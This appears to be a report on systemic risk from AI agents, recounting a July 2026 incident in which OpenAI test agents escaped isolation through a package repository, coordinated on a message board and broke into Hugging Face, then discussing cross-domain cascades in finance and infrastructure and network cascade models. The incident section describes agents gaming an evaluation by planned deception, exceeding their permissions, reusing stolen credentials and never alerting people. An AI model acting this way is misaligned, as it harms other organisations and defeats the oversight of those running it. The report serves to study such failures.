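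Cutting agents off from each other completely can reduce the number of tasks they solve. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, independent teams solved 37% of tasks, while teams that communicated solved between 45% and 48%. Part of that gap arises because nothing checked the independent teams' combined answer, so it overstates the effect of isolation alone. The effect also depends on the task. On a benchmark of command-line work, the independent teams did slightly better than a single agent, and the centralised ones did 19% worse.

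Inspection slows the work instead. Centralised teams, in which a coordinator reviews everyone's work, took almost four times as many turns as a single agent, though those turns also covered dividing up the tasks and combining the answers. Inspection can also block useful material. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that checked notes before they entered memory caught every contaminated note from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that read like instructions. In a bakery, such a note might be the owner's request to pay the mill first. A 2025 study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, likewise found that defences against instructions that spread between agents can impair collaboration.

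Because a few documents and agents cause most of the spread, a deployer can reduce the work of inspection by starting with those. It can also require each recipient to check a consequential action against its own permissions, regardless of what an earlier agent had begun. Another option is to restrict what agents can send each other. If the mill's agent can send the bakery's agent only an invoice number, an amount and a date, the message has very little room for an instruction or a strategy, although a wrong amount still gets through. But the note about the €200 delivery surcharge would not fit either, so the bookkeeper would have to telephone the mill.

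## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

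### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's training and test agents often had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which many agents shared.

According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that required online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the repository asking other agents for a file it lacked. More agents found these notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board.

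On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory to pass messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused the repository to fail. This time OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the repository, closed the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

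The rebuild erased the messages but did not change the models. The main model was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of that training took place while the first message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed training runs that had contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and that serious cases of unauthorised messaging had become more common. Some of the workarounds had earned rewards, which make a behaviour more likely later in training. Such changes during training are harder to reverse than a false note in an agent's memory, because every new session starts from the same trained model. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board by a different method.

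### Tasks that no model could solve

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had larger reasoning budgets. More reasoning can thus make an agent more dangerous, at least when it has no legitimate way to finish its task.

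### The message board and the attack

Three hours after the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work. One long-running agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and Wijk and colleagues traced work by 9 of 30 sampled agents back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

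Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Much of what they did next was an attempt to pass this expected check by deception. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

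The agents targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about the test. The company's own reconstruction, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified around 60 as primarily seeking information about the scorer, and around 30 as primarily seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

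On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. The agents got out of their test environment and into other companies' systems by combining previously unknown software flaws with exposed credentials. About 95% of the attacking agents used the research model. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

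Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, more than 90% joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent, however, called the activity malicious and stayed out. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

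Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data. It discovered its role only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

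### What the agents damaged

| Organisation | What the agents did | Established damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Took over the package repository and, on 19 July, part of the research computing systems | An outage, 956 secrets read, and systems to rebuild |
| JFrog | Exploited unknown flaws in the copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran | Urgent fixes for all its customers |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud host | Took full control of the customer's container and launched attacks from it | Unauthorised use of the container, but no breach of Modal's own platform |
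| A user of an unnamed storage service | Used leaked credentials to store files for the attack | Unauthorised use of one account |
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 production workers and gained full control of at least one machine | Access to five customer datasets, four private code repositories copied, and credentials stolen |

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The takeover of its research systems on 19 July came after the attack on Hugging Face and played no part in it. The flaw that agents found in one company's test system was also present in software that many others relied on. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that its cloud customers already had the fix, while customers running their own copies had to upgrade.

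In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and that its published software was clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the absence of an unauthorised release does not show that the agents lacked the access to make changes. OpenAI's account supports this. The agents modified a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed a change to its software, although the change never reached a release.

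When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, regardless of the context. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

All the established damage was at AI and software organisations. None of these accounts describes harm in other sectors, such as healthcare, banking or power. The incident was a cascade because a failure in one company's test led to break-ins elsewhere, but it was not systemic in the ordinary sense. It might have spread much further if the agents had altered a public model or software package that thousands of organisations download.

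### Why the growth curve does not give a reproduction number

The rise from one agent to 1,200 does not by itself show how many others each agent affected, because OpenAI launched the agents in batches, with further groups starting on 10 and 11 July. Suppose that 5% of all agents find the board by themselves, and that a company launches 1,000 agents on the first day, 2,000 on the second and 4,000 on the third. The board gains 50, then 100, then 200 agents. Analysing this growth as an epidemic would give a reproduction number of 2, meaning that each agent affected two others, although no agent affected any other.

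The early figures do not fit steady growth either. The number of agents that had posted reached 53 after three hours but only 76 after six. If all of them had descended from the first agent, the doubling time would have lengthened from about half an hour to almost six hours. More likely, many agents were already searching the same repository and found the board at about the same time.

They were searching there because they had so much in common. Most used the same model, many had unsolvable tasks, and all wanted a passing score. Some did the same things independently. For example, the founder of the main message board did not know that agents had set up a smaller one about five hours earlier. Among the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues classified, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping other agents. An agent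 could have several motives, but the pattern suggests that a common cause accounted for much of the apparent spread.

Even the genuine contacts are hard to count, because a single post could reach hundreds of agents and an agent could read hundreds of posts before joining. It is often impossible to tell which agent affected which. The fall in activity on 12 July does not measure recovery, because most of the agents that stopped had not corrected themselves.

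The attack did spread from agent to agent. Agents reused credentials and attack tools that others had posted, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one confirmed a way in. To estimate a reproduction number for this contagion, researchers would need to compare similar batches of agents with and without access to the board, and record which messages each agent read before it changed course.

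### What the investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data they examined dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's research systems or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so the account of the warning signs in May relies on OpenAI's own statements.

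Between visits, the investigators' access grew from about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, to about 1,300, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. They could not run the research model themselves. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

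OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings but acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, though Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness.

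### A misalignment warning or a security failure

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, treated the incident as a major warning about misalignment. In the typical published case from six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to undermine their own evaluation. Cotra wrote that, compared with those earlier cases, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra also expected that within another six months, leading agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

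The growth in scale and cooperation is well documented, but "more than halfway" is an impression, not a measurement. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they tried to hide from people. Cotra accepts that the agents made little effort to be stealthy, but thinks they could easily have tried harder if people had been the ones they needed to fool.

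Others focus more on the systems and the company around the models. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues, though he still finds the incidents worrying. Dubach considers model-only explanations weak because security, tools and identity checks surround the model. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and disrupted the early internet, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

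Fixing flaws faster, as JFrog says companies must, would not have been enough on its own here. OpenAI had closed the first set of flaws by 6 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

OpenAI accepts both readings. It describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned under a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and it lists weaknesses in its isolation, monitoring and incident response. OpenAI's position is the most convincing of the three. Better isolation could have stopped the attack whatever the agents were trying to do, and a different decision on 27 June might have stopped it too, but poor isolation does not explain why nearly every agent active on the board joined in.

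OpenAI's tests after the incident also point to both causes. Preliminary results suggest that the models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and standing instructions OpenAI uses for its public products. That reduction may not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If one agent in ten would otherwise attempt a break-in, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 30 attempts among 30,000 agents, and a single successful attempt can give the other agents credentials.

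## How harm crosses from one domain to another

A domain is a sector with its own functions and supervisors, such as health or finance. The Hugging Face intrusion would have had to cross from the software industry into another domain to delay surgery or stop people's wages. Failures already cross domains without AI. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, they spread from gas-fired power stations to the wider electricity system, the water supply and the petrochemical industry, according to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*. People died, and no single operator was responsible.

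### How domains depend on each other

In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) distinguished four types of link between infrastructures. Two infrastructures have a physical interdependency if each needs something material from the other, like a railway that carries coal to the power station that supplies its electricity. An infrastructure has a cyber interdependency if it depends on information sent through computer networks. Infrastructures have a geographic interdependency if a single local event can damage several of them, for example where a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge. Logical interdependency covers everything else, including links through human decisions, such as when cheap petrol brings more holidaymakers onto the roads and causes traffic jams. A health-care planning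 course at Penn State World Campus uses these types to look for weak points in the systems that hospitals rely on.

Agents mostly add cyber links, but they can also turn a logical link into a cyber one. A depositor who reads bad news about a bank may take a weekend to decide whether to move their savings. An agent with permission to move the money could do so within minutes of the news.

Harm can pass from one domain to another in several ways. A service that others need may stop, as in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. False information may set off automatic decisions, as the false Associated Press tweet did in 2013. Many actors may respond alike to the same event, as in the flash crash of 2010. Losses may also pass through contracts. The three events are precedents for these kinds of harm, but no AI agent caused them.

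### A service that others need stops

In 1998 the Galaxy IV communications satellite failed, and hospitals could no longer page their doctors. *Controlling Cascading Failure* describes such indirect effects, in which an infrastructure delivers less than usual even though it has not itself malfunctioned.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software that protects Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, including $1.9 billion in health care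 and $1.15 billion in banking.

The crashes were a common-cause failure, because the update disabled each machine directly. The cascade began when crews could not fly and clinics could not open patients' records. An agent could start the same sequence by deleting a database that other companies use or by changing a widely installed program. If hospitals depended on agents for scheduling, an outage at the agents' supplier could also start it, even if no agent had made a mistake.

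### Software acts on false information

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House denied the report. Many observers blamed trading programs that scan headlines, but people trade on headlines too, and the price figures do not show how much of the fall each caused.

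The hackers had no access to any stock exchange, but their false statement crossed from public information into finance because traders and programs treated the source as reliable. Agents could carry false information into more domains, because they can act on far more than share prices. Mohanty cites a researcher's warning that an agent might take drastic action because of regulatory information that only looks credible. A false report of a food recall, for example, might lead purchasing agents to cancel deliveries, and shops would still have empty shelves after the report was corrected. But an agent can look for a second source before it acts, so a well-designed one might be less likely to act on a false report than a program that only scans for keywords.

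### Losses pass through contracts

Two companies that share no software can still harm each other through a loan, an insurance policy or an unpaid bill. If a bakery's AI agent mistakenly pays out €42,000 and the bakery then misses a loan repayment, its bank bears part of the loss.

The most important such contracts for financial stability are those that let investors trade with borrowed money. When prices fall, these investors may have to sell to repay their lenders, which pushes prices down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) describes how, in a severe stress, this selling could pass losses back to the banks that lent the money. After the US midterm elections that month, AI-related shares fell sharply and such selling by some hedge funds amplified the fall, but the effects on other markets were limited.

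Harm from AI agents could also reach the financial system through the AI industry's borrowing. The Bank of England expects bond sales by the largest cloud companies to exceed $305 billion in 2026, around 8% of all investment-grade bonds issued worldwide, and some AI companies also finance one another in return for commitments about future revenue. A serious agent failure that drove away a developer's customers could therefore harm its lenders, even if no agent had accessed a bank's systems. No agent failure has yet harmed lenders in this way.

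Insurance contracts can also absorb harm by spreading a loss across many policyholders, so that it need not ruin the company that suffered it. But Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

### Many actors respond alike

On 6 May 2010, with markets already falling, a US fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. A joint investigation by US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts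 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At its lowest, the Dow was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. The selling had spread from futures to individual shares, and many firms' automated systems stopped trading because prices were moving so sharply. With few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier, some at a cent. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., less than half an hour after the program started. The single large sale may not fully explain the crash. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to it.

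The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Each program followed a rule that could have worked on an ordinary day, but together the rules removed the buyers that all the programs relied on. Agents could produce the same result without sharing a model, although a shared model would make similar responses more likely. The crash stayed within finance, so it is a precedent for how quickly programs can respond together, but not for such a response spreading to hospitals or power grids.

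### Three agents in one bank

Mohanty gives a hypothetical example that combines several of these channels. A retail bank has an onboarding agent that verifies new customers' identities, a credit agent that decides on loans and a transaction agent that pays out the money. A foreign attacker exploits a weakness in the onboarding agent's workflow to open accounts for people who do not exist. The credit agent relies on the verification and approves loans to these fake customers, and the transaction agent sends the money abroad before staff notice. The attacker also steals real customers' identity data.

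Only the onboarding agent has failed in the ordinary sense. The other two do their jobs correctly with false information. If they rely on the first agent's identity check, the bank has one check, though it may believe it has three. Suppose that each agent, checking independently, would miss one forged identity in a hundred. If all three checked, one in a million would get through, or an average of 0.1 out of 100,000 forged applications. If only the first agent checks, 1,000 get through, and at €5,000 of credit each the bank loses €5 million.

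| Step in the example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets invented customers past the onboarding agent | Supposed, although experiments have manipulated other agents |
| The credit agent accepts the false verification | Supposed in banking, although models in the RogueHandoff-20 tests often continued unsafe work they had inherited |
| The transaction agent pays before anyone intervenes | Supposed, although payment software routinely carries out valid commands without review |
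| The attacker takes customer data abroad | Supposed here, although the thieves in the Drift case took data from many companies |
| The harm spreads to the country or to relations between states | Supposed |

There is also evidence that attackers use agents themselves. Mohanty cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage, including stealing passwords and data, with little human involvement.

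Mohanty sorts the possible harm into five levels: individual, organisational, national, societal and geopolitical. The bank fraud would directly cause harm at the individual level, to customers whose data the attacker stole, and at the organisational level, through the bank's own losses. It might become a national problem if many banks had bought the same onboarding agent, a societal one if people stopped trusting online banking, and a geopolitical one if a government blamed another state for the attack. The data theft could also spread harm to other domains, because criminals can use stolen identities to claim benefits or open phone accounts.

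The levels are useful for listing who might suffer, and Mohanty notes that harm need not move through them in order. The levels do not show how likely harm is to spread from one to another. Harm at the geopolitical level, in particular, depends on decisions that people in government may take weeks to make.

### What agents could do to finance

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

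The Bank gave its fullest warning between those two statements, in *Agents of change*, a speech by Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). She named cyberattacks as the most immediate concern, ahead of trading. Agents can find software weaknesses and combine them, and a weakness in a common program exposes many banks at once. Fixing it quickly is also risky, because an attacker can study the fix to learn what it repairs, then attack companies that have not yet installed it. A hurried fix can also fail, as CrowdStrike's update did.

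Breeden warned that trading agents that respond alike to the same trigger could worsen a fall in prices, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Safe responses by individual firms would not be enough to protect the market, because selling a falling share can be sensible for one firm but harmful if every firm does it.

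Agents might also speed up bank runs. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this possibility in a November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) summarises his scenario, in which customers' agents watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits together, so a run develops in minutes.

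The speed of withdrawals alone can determine whether a bank survives. Suppose a sound bank has enough cash to repay 15% of its deposits and needs four hours to arrange an emergency loan from the central bank. If customers withdraw 1% of deposits an hour, the cash lasts 15 hours and the loan arrives in time. If their AI agents withdraw 1% a minute, the bank runs out of cash in 15 minutes, well before the loan arrives.

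Bank runs were already fast before AI agents. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. But those customers were mostly companies with large uninsured balances. Experts interviewed in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought technical hurdles and ordinary depositors' inertia made a run by consumer agents unlikely any time soon.

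Supervisors have observed much less than these scenarios describe. According to Breeden, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and shoppers mainly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves. Christine Lagarde, who chairs the European Systemic Risk Board, gave a similar account in September. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks used generative AI, mostly with limited autonomy, but agents were starting to gain more discretion over trading strategies, as The Brussels Times reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Large US banks have seen agents try to act inside customers' accounts and cannot always tell whether the customer agreed, though Bot Mutiny notes that Barr did not say how many attempts there were.

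Official warnings about AI and finance cover more than agents. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, was one of three bodies that flagged AI as a threat in the summer of 2026. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists their reasons as high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity. A fall in overvalued AI shares could do great damage even if every agent worked perfectly.

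### Whether a cascade across domains is only hypothetical

No public account up to early December 2026 appears to document a cascade in which an agent's failure in one domain caused failures in another. Descriptions of one are explicitly hypothetical. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a scenario that starts with a minor bug at an internet company in July 2028. Agents rush to rent servers elsewhere, other agents mistake the requests for an attack, electricity demand jumps, and the resulting disruption spreads to roads and stock markets. In *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor likewise treats a market collapse caused by trading agents as a plausible future event.

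Sceptics can also point to the Bank of England's judgement in November that the UK financial system had been resilient and that trouble in one market had spread little to others. The Bank cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of one supplier disrupting many firms, but did not attribute either to AI agents.

The main reply is that past calm is a poor guide to future risk while domains are becoming more closely connected. The Bank's committee thinks growing use of AI makes firms more dependent on common suppliers and creates new dependencies. This is plausible, but so far it rests more on judgement than on measurement. UK authorities will not start collecting consistent reports on financial firms' most important suppliers until 18 March 2027. More connections can also make a system safer, as when a company with two cloud providers switches to the second after the first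 fails.

A few years without a cascade are weak evidence about how likely one is. If a cascade had a 20% chance of occurring each year, there would still be a 51% chance of seeing none in three years. Agents also had fewer permissions for much of the recent past than they do now, so the record is an even weaker guide to the years ahead. It is still evidence against any claim that such cascades are already common. Harm has spread through each channel without agents, and agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. No recorded case combines the two, so warnings about such a cascade are forecasts.

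### Trading halts and manual fallbacks

The flash crash began to reverse after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and prices then steadied. The wider halt, which would have stopped trading in all US shares, did not take effect because the Dow had not fallen by the required 10%.

US regulators later lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt, so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes. They also introduced price limits for individual shares. Trading across the market halted four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and resumed in an orderly way each time. Prices kept falling for some days afterwards, since a halt gives people time to think but does not remove their reasons for selling.

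Badly designed trading halts can make market disruption worse. On 24 August 2015 the price limits caused 1,278 halts in 471 US shares and exchange-traded funds, according to SEC staff. Traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the scheme's fourth day, the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening. Many analysts thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling.

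Automatic trading halts are fast enough for AI agents. High-frequency programs trade in far less than a thousandth of a second, while a language model usually needs seconds or longer to decide on its next step, unless it has written a faster program to trade for it. The agents' behavior during the pause is a harder problem, because if they all conclude that they should sell, they will all do so when trading resumes.

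Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. In 2010 many firms in effect switched off their own programs one by one, and the remaining trades were made at absurd prices because the buyers had gone. A switch that stopped only the agents could have the same effect if agents were doing much of the buying. Pausing all trading at once avoids that problem, but it works only where one operator controls the market. No equivalent halt covers all deposits, which move between thousands of banks at all hours.

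People are too slow to be the main safeguard. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that, in one attempt to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. A separate program that enforced a limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders within seconds.

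Manual fallbacks are meant to keep a service going after the automatic systems have stopped. They can be slower than those systems, but they have to last until the repair is finished. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but staff had to restart many of the affected computers by hand, and it took about ten days for roughly 99% of them to come back online. Meanwhile, hospitals worked on paper and airline staff wrote out boarding passes.

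Breeden asked whether important banks should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. Another option is for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022 to keep services running during the war. Each option helps only if the replacement does not share the original fault.

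Fallbacks also have limited capacity, and staff who rarely use them forget how. The bakery's bookkeeper can phone the bank and pay the mill without the agent, but a bank with ten million customers cannot serve them all by phone. Its fallback has to cover only essential payments, such as wages and benefits, and other payments have to wait.

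## Mathematical models of cascades

How far a failure would spread if unchecked determines how large a manual fallback must be and how quickly a halt must act. No agent failure is known to have set off failures in other domains, so there is no record to estimate this spread from. The available models come from research on fads, infrastructure and bank debts. They treat a system as a network of nodes, such as people, companies or power stations, joined by links. They differ in what makes a node fail, which largely determines whether extra links make the network safer or more dangerous.

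### Nodes that fail when enough neighbours have failed

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) examines why most small shocks to a network have little effect while a few, apparently no different, spread through all of it. In the model, a node fails permanently once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold, φ. "Failing" can also mean adopting a fad, a technology or a false belief.

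Suppose that agents at many bakeries consult each other about the price of flour, and each accepts a wrong price once at least 18% of the agents it consults have accepted it. (Watts used this threshold, φ = 0.18, in the paper's main example.) An agent that consults five others accepts the wrong price after one of them does, because one is 20% of five. An agent that consults six accepts it only after two of them do, because one is less than 17% of six. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. A node with k neighbours is vulnerable when φ ≤ 1/k, so here the vulnerable agents are those with five neighbours or fewer.

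One failure can travel far only if vulnerable nodes are linked to each other in a cluster that runs through the whole network. Watts proved that, in a very large network with random links, such a cluster exists when

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes that have k neighbours, ρₖ is the share of those nodes that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The sum over all k, divided by z, gives the average number of further links along which a failure spreads after reaching a node over a random link. The factor k appears because a random link is more likely to lead to a node with many links, and k − 1 appears because the failure arrived over one of the node's links. The result works like the reproduction number, and large cascades become possible when it is above 1.

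With a threshold of 18% and random links, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of neighbours | Nodes with five neighbours or fewer | Onward links per failure | Global cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 92% | 1.9 | Yes |
| 5 | 62% | 1.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 45% | 0.9 | No |
| 8 | 19% | 0.3 | No |

When links are scarce, nearly every node is vulnerable, but the network is fragmented, so a failure can't spread far. Adding links joins the fragments and helps the cascade spread. Beyond a certain point, more links hinder it, because each neighbour becomes a smaller share of a node's total and few nodes will fail when only one neighbour does. In this example, cascades are possible only when nodes have between about 1.02 and 5.8 neighbours on average.

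Global cascades are harder to foresee near the upper limit than near the lower one. Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, and small ones are the most common. Near the upper limit, almost every shock dies out at once, but the rare one that spreads reaches the whole network, because nodes that could resist one failed neighbour then have several. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours. The system appeared safe in 999 of them, and in the remaining one a global cascade reached practically every node.

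According to the formula, even that one cascade should not have happened, because 6.14 is above the upper limit, but the formula is exact only for infinite networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found more such cascades in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, where a failure can spread from one cluster of vulnerable nodes to another. A deployer with a few hundred agents therefore could not treat the limit as a safe boundary.

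The location of the first failure also matters. If a share S of all nodes belongs to the large vulnerable cluster, a failed node with k neighbours touches that cluster with probability 1 − (1 − S)^k. For S = 2%, this is about 10% for a node with five neighbours and 64% for one with fifty. Networks where a few nodes have very many links are more resistant to random failures but more exposed to the failure of one of those hubs.

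Differences between the nodes' thresholds have the opposite effect and make global cascades possible over a wider range of conditions. This complicates the idea that a mix of AI models is safer than a single one. Different models fail together less often, but a mix may include some with low thresholds, which can spread a failure that a uniform population would have stopped. Nobody has shown that this happens among agents, but a deployer can't assume that diversity only helps.

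Extra links make it easier for a disease to spread, but they can make it harder for a threshold cascade. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, gives the same critical value for both, roughly 1/k, when every node has k neighbours. With five neighbours each, a disease spreads widely if its chance of passing along a link is above 20%, while a threshold cascade can spread widely if the threshold is below 20%. With ten neighbours each, both figures fall to 10%, which is easier for the disease to exceed but harder for the threshold to stay below. An instruction that an agent copies on first sight behaves like the disease, while a wrong price that an agent accepts only after hearing it from several others fits Watts's threshold model better.

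The model gives every neighbour equal weight and assumes that links are random and do not change during the cascade. Agents in one company would probably consult each other far more than they consult outsiders, so their links would not be random. Watts described random networks as a first approximation rather than a highly realistic model.

### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) asked how much damage two networks that depend on each other can take before both stop working.

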